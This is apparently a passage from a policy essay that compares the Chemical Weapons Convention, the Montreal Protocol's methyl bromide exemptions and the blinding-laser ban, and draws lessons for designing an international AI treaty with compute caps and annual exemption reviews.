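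In March, Russia had argued in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) that the proposal could harm medicine, where companies were developing inhaled insulin and painkillers. This objection was weak because the decision expressly leaves other permitted purposes alone. Russia also complained that the text neither lists nor defines the forbidden chemicals. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the news agency TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances. Governments could honestly disagree about whether some of them are covered, but a fixed list would have let police switch to a compound that was not on it.

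Russia's legal objection was stronger. It argued that the decision created new obligations without an amendment or ratification. Under the Vienna Convention, an agreed interpretation needs the agreement of the treaty's parties, and ten had voted against this one. Quinn (2021), in *OPCW*, reported that South Korea voted for the decision but did not think it created any obligations. The State of Palestine (2021) supported the aim but abstained on procedural grounds. The best answer to Russia is that the Chemical Weapons Convention already limited police to types of chemicals suited to police work, which excludes a gas that kills about one hostage in seven.

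The 85 governments reinterpreted the treaty without amending it, much as the Reagan administration tried to do with the ABM Treaty in 1985. Unlike the administration, they acted together and made the limit stricter, but a future two-thirds majority could use the same method to loosen it. The governments also asked the Scientific Advisory Board to keep reviewing the evidence, so anyone who claims a new gas is safer would at least have to convince independent chemists.

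The convention's rules have held up better than compliance with them. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024 (Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026)). Russia denied poisoning him and argued that epibatidine falls outside the convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The convention covers any toxic chemical that a state uses to kill someone, so it would cover epibatidine if Russia poisoned Navalny, but this definition cannot establish who gave him the toxin.

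Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, also accuses Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. The convention allows police to use these agents but bans them as a method of warfare. Inspectors have also missed weapons. In May 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reported, they needed the new Syrian government's help to find a large undeclared stock in Syria, which had joined the convention in 2013. Members can also weaken inspections by paying late. About a quarter of the OPCW's 2026 budget had not arrived by late November, so its head told all divisions to pause operations from 1 December (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026)).

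### The Montreal Protocol and methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of each listed ozone-destroying substance a country may produce and consume. To add a substance, the parties have to amend the protocol, and each state must ratify the amendment. But they can tighten the limits on a listed substance through an "adjustment", which binds every party about six months after formal notice. An adjustment needs two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, though they could outvote a government that held out.

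Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers injected into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds, especially before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The parties listed it in 1992. In 1997 they agreed to phase it out by 2005 in developed countries and by 2015 in developing ones, except for "critical uses". To get this exemption, a government had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It also had to show that they were keeping their use and emissions low and looking for substitutes.

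The strongest pressure came from American farmers. California strawberry growers said that alternatives worked poorly on hilly land and that state rules limited the main one, 1,3-dichloropropene. Florida tomato growers faced restrictions on the same chemical because it could seep through porous limestone into the groundwater. These obstacles were real, but the growers also had a financial interest in keeping a product that worked.

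The protocol's Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, whose members came from governments, universities and industry, tested the claims crop by crop. It compared yields in field trials of methyl bromide and its substitutes, checked the doses, and expected growers to use less by covering their fields with plastic film that trapped the gas. In a hypothetical case, a government might request 350 tonnes to treat 1,000 hectares at 350 kilograms each. If the committee found that 600 hectares had no alternative and that 200 kilograms per hectare would be enough under the film, it would recommend 120 tonnes. The parties made the final decision, usually for one year at a time.

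The first round went badly for the phase-out. Developed countries requested about 18,700 tonnes for 2005, and the parties approved about 16,000 after an extra meeting in March 2004. The United States got 37 percent of its 1991 consumption, more than the 30 percent that the phase-out schedule had allowed in 2003 and 2004, although part of it had to come from existing stocks. Critics could reasonably say that the exemption had swallowed the rule. In later years it shrank:

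| Year | US critical-use exemption (tonnes, approximate) | Share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,360 | 21% |
| 2011 | 2,060 | 8% |
| 2014 | 440 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |

The amount of methyl bromide the United States could use under the Montreal Protocol's critical-use exemptions kept falling even after the manufacturer of a promising substitute, methyl iodide, withdrew it from the American market in 2012. The country received no such exemption after 2016. Growers found other chemicals and methods, and because they had to justify their needs again each year, the government could not simply keep an old exemption after a substitute appeared.

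The Montreal Protocol's controls on methyl bromide had gaps. American companies held large stocks from before the phase-out, and environmentalists sued the US government for allowing more new production than they thought the parties' decisions permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that those decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The protocol also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine, such as fumigating timber before export, without a cap. Countries still use roughly 10,000 tonnes a year this way. The contrast with uses that were reviewed annually suggests that the reviews mattered, but quarantine users also have fewer substitutes, partly because importing countries demand treatments they know will kill pests.

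Governments report their own production and trade, but scientists can check those reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 they showed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foam-making gas, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019.

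### The ban on blinding lasers

In the early 1990s, several countries were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. The US Army had a rifle-mounted laser for attacking optical sights, which could also damage eyes, and a Chinese company advertised a similar weapon at arms fairs in 1995. Sweden and the ICRC campaigned for a ban. The Pentagon resisted at first because it feared a ban would also restrict the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. Some officers also asked why the law should forbid blinding an enemy they could lawfully kill. The ICRC replied that a cheap weapon could leave large numbers of people blind for life and that doctors could do little for them.

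The Pentagon changed its policy on blinding lasers in September 1995, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a ban by consensus the next month. The ban forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, even if this is only one of a weapon's combat functions. It does not forbid states to develop or make such lasers, and it provides for no inspections. It also exempts incidental blindness from lawful uses of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment.

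The protocol's use of the word "unenhanced" leaves a large loophole. Binoculars that magnify seven times can let about 50 times as much laser light into the eye. A laser too weak to harm a bare eye might therefore blind a soldier using binoculars, and its designers could say they had built it to disable the binoculars. Armies have since bought "dazzlers", which temporarily overwhelm the eyes, and powerful lasers that burn through drones. The protocol allows both, although soldiers must take precautions against blinding people permanently. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale, but armies gave up only a narrow class of weapons, so the ban has faced little pressure.

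### Whether design or low cost explains the results

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol | Blinding laser protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | By purpose, with lists for inspection | By substance and quantity | By design purpose |
| Independent technical review | Advisory board | Committee that tests each exemption request | None |
| Verification | Declarations and inspections | National reports, with outside checks of the air | None |
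| Voting rule | Two thirds for lists and decisions; one vote can block an amendment | Two thirds for adjustments, with majorities in both groups of countries | Consensus |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Other pesticides and methods | Other weapons, including other lasers |

The only feature all three agreements share is the availability of substitutes. Three cases are too few to show which of the other features matter, but the Biological Weapons Convention helps. It also defines its ban by purpose but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Defining a ban by purpose can keep it from becoming outdated, but does little to make governments obey it.

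Sceptics might say that all three agreements lasted because they demanded little of the great powers. This is mostly true of the laser ban, and it also fits the Montreal Protocol's original limits. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting the main ozone-destroying gases would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, largely by preventing skin cancer. In the repeated game, the payoff from cheating (T) was lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation (R), and the United States had no reason to cheat even if others did.

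The United States spent tens of billions of dollars destroying its chemical weapons and finished in 2023, eleven years after a deadline that Russia and Libya also missed. But countries gave up little military power by disarming, since troops with masks and protective suits can survive most chemical attacks. This explains much of the compliance with the ban. Governments have broken it mainly where they saw more to gain. Syria's former government gassed people who had little protection, and irritant gas can drive soldiers out of trenches.

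The sceptic's explanation accounts less well for changes in the rules. Russia did not want Novichoks listed after the Salisbury poisonings, but it accepted a deal once it could no longer count on a veto. Methyl bromide is the best evidence against the sceptic, because American farmers wanted to keep using it and their government fought for them. The United States could have left the Montreal Protocol with a year's notice, but it stayed while its exemption fell to zero. Better substitutes also made staying cheaper each year, so this case cannot fully separate the effects of good design from those of falling costs.

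### What an AI agreement could copy

An AI treaty could combine a broad ban with technical lists, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The ban might cover any AI system that a state builds to attack another country's infrastructure, while inspectors would use compute thresholds only to decide where to look. An outdated threshold would then weaken inspections but not make a banned system legal. A ban by purpose works less well against a general-purpose model that is dangerous whatever its owner intends, since nearly every developer has a lawful purpose. The convention's rule that "types and quantities" must be consistent with the stated purpose would help a little. For example, a company that claims to be training a model to read X-rays should not need a 10²⁵ FLOP run on all kinds of text.

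The methyl bromide procedure would be the easiest to copy. A developer that wanted to exceed a cap would request a specific amount of compute for a specific use, show why smaller or narrower models would not work, and apply again the next year. Outside experts would test the request, though an AI treaty would first need experts that rival governments trusted, and a fund to pay them that would not run out if members paid late.

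The parties could also make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it. For example, a two-thirds vote could lower a compute cap for everyone, while raising it would require consensus. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a simple majority of its council do either. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's might reassure great powers that fear being outvoted. An AI treaty could require separate majorities among the countries with the most chips and among the rest.

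Other advantages of these agreements would be hard to reproduce in an AI treaty. Strawberry growers could switch to another pesticide, but a government that gave up the most capable AI would have no equivalent, only narrow systems that could replace it for some tasks. Training runs also leave no gas in the atmosphere for other countries to measure. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its cooling equipment, but not what its chips are computing. The laser ban came before armies had invested heavily in the weapons, whereas companies and armies already depend on AI. Governments could still ban systems more capable than today's before anyone depends on them.

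An overly generous exemption would also have longer-lasting effects in an AI treaty. Methyl bromide released under such an exemption mostly leaves the air within a few years, but a trained model remains, so the treaty would need rules on who may keep and run models trained under an exemption.
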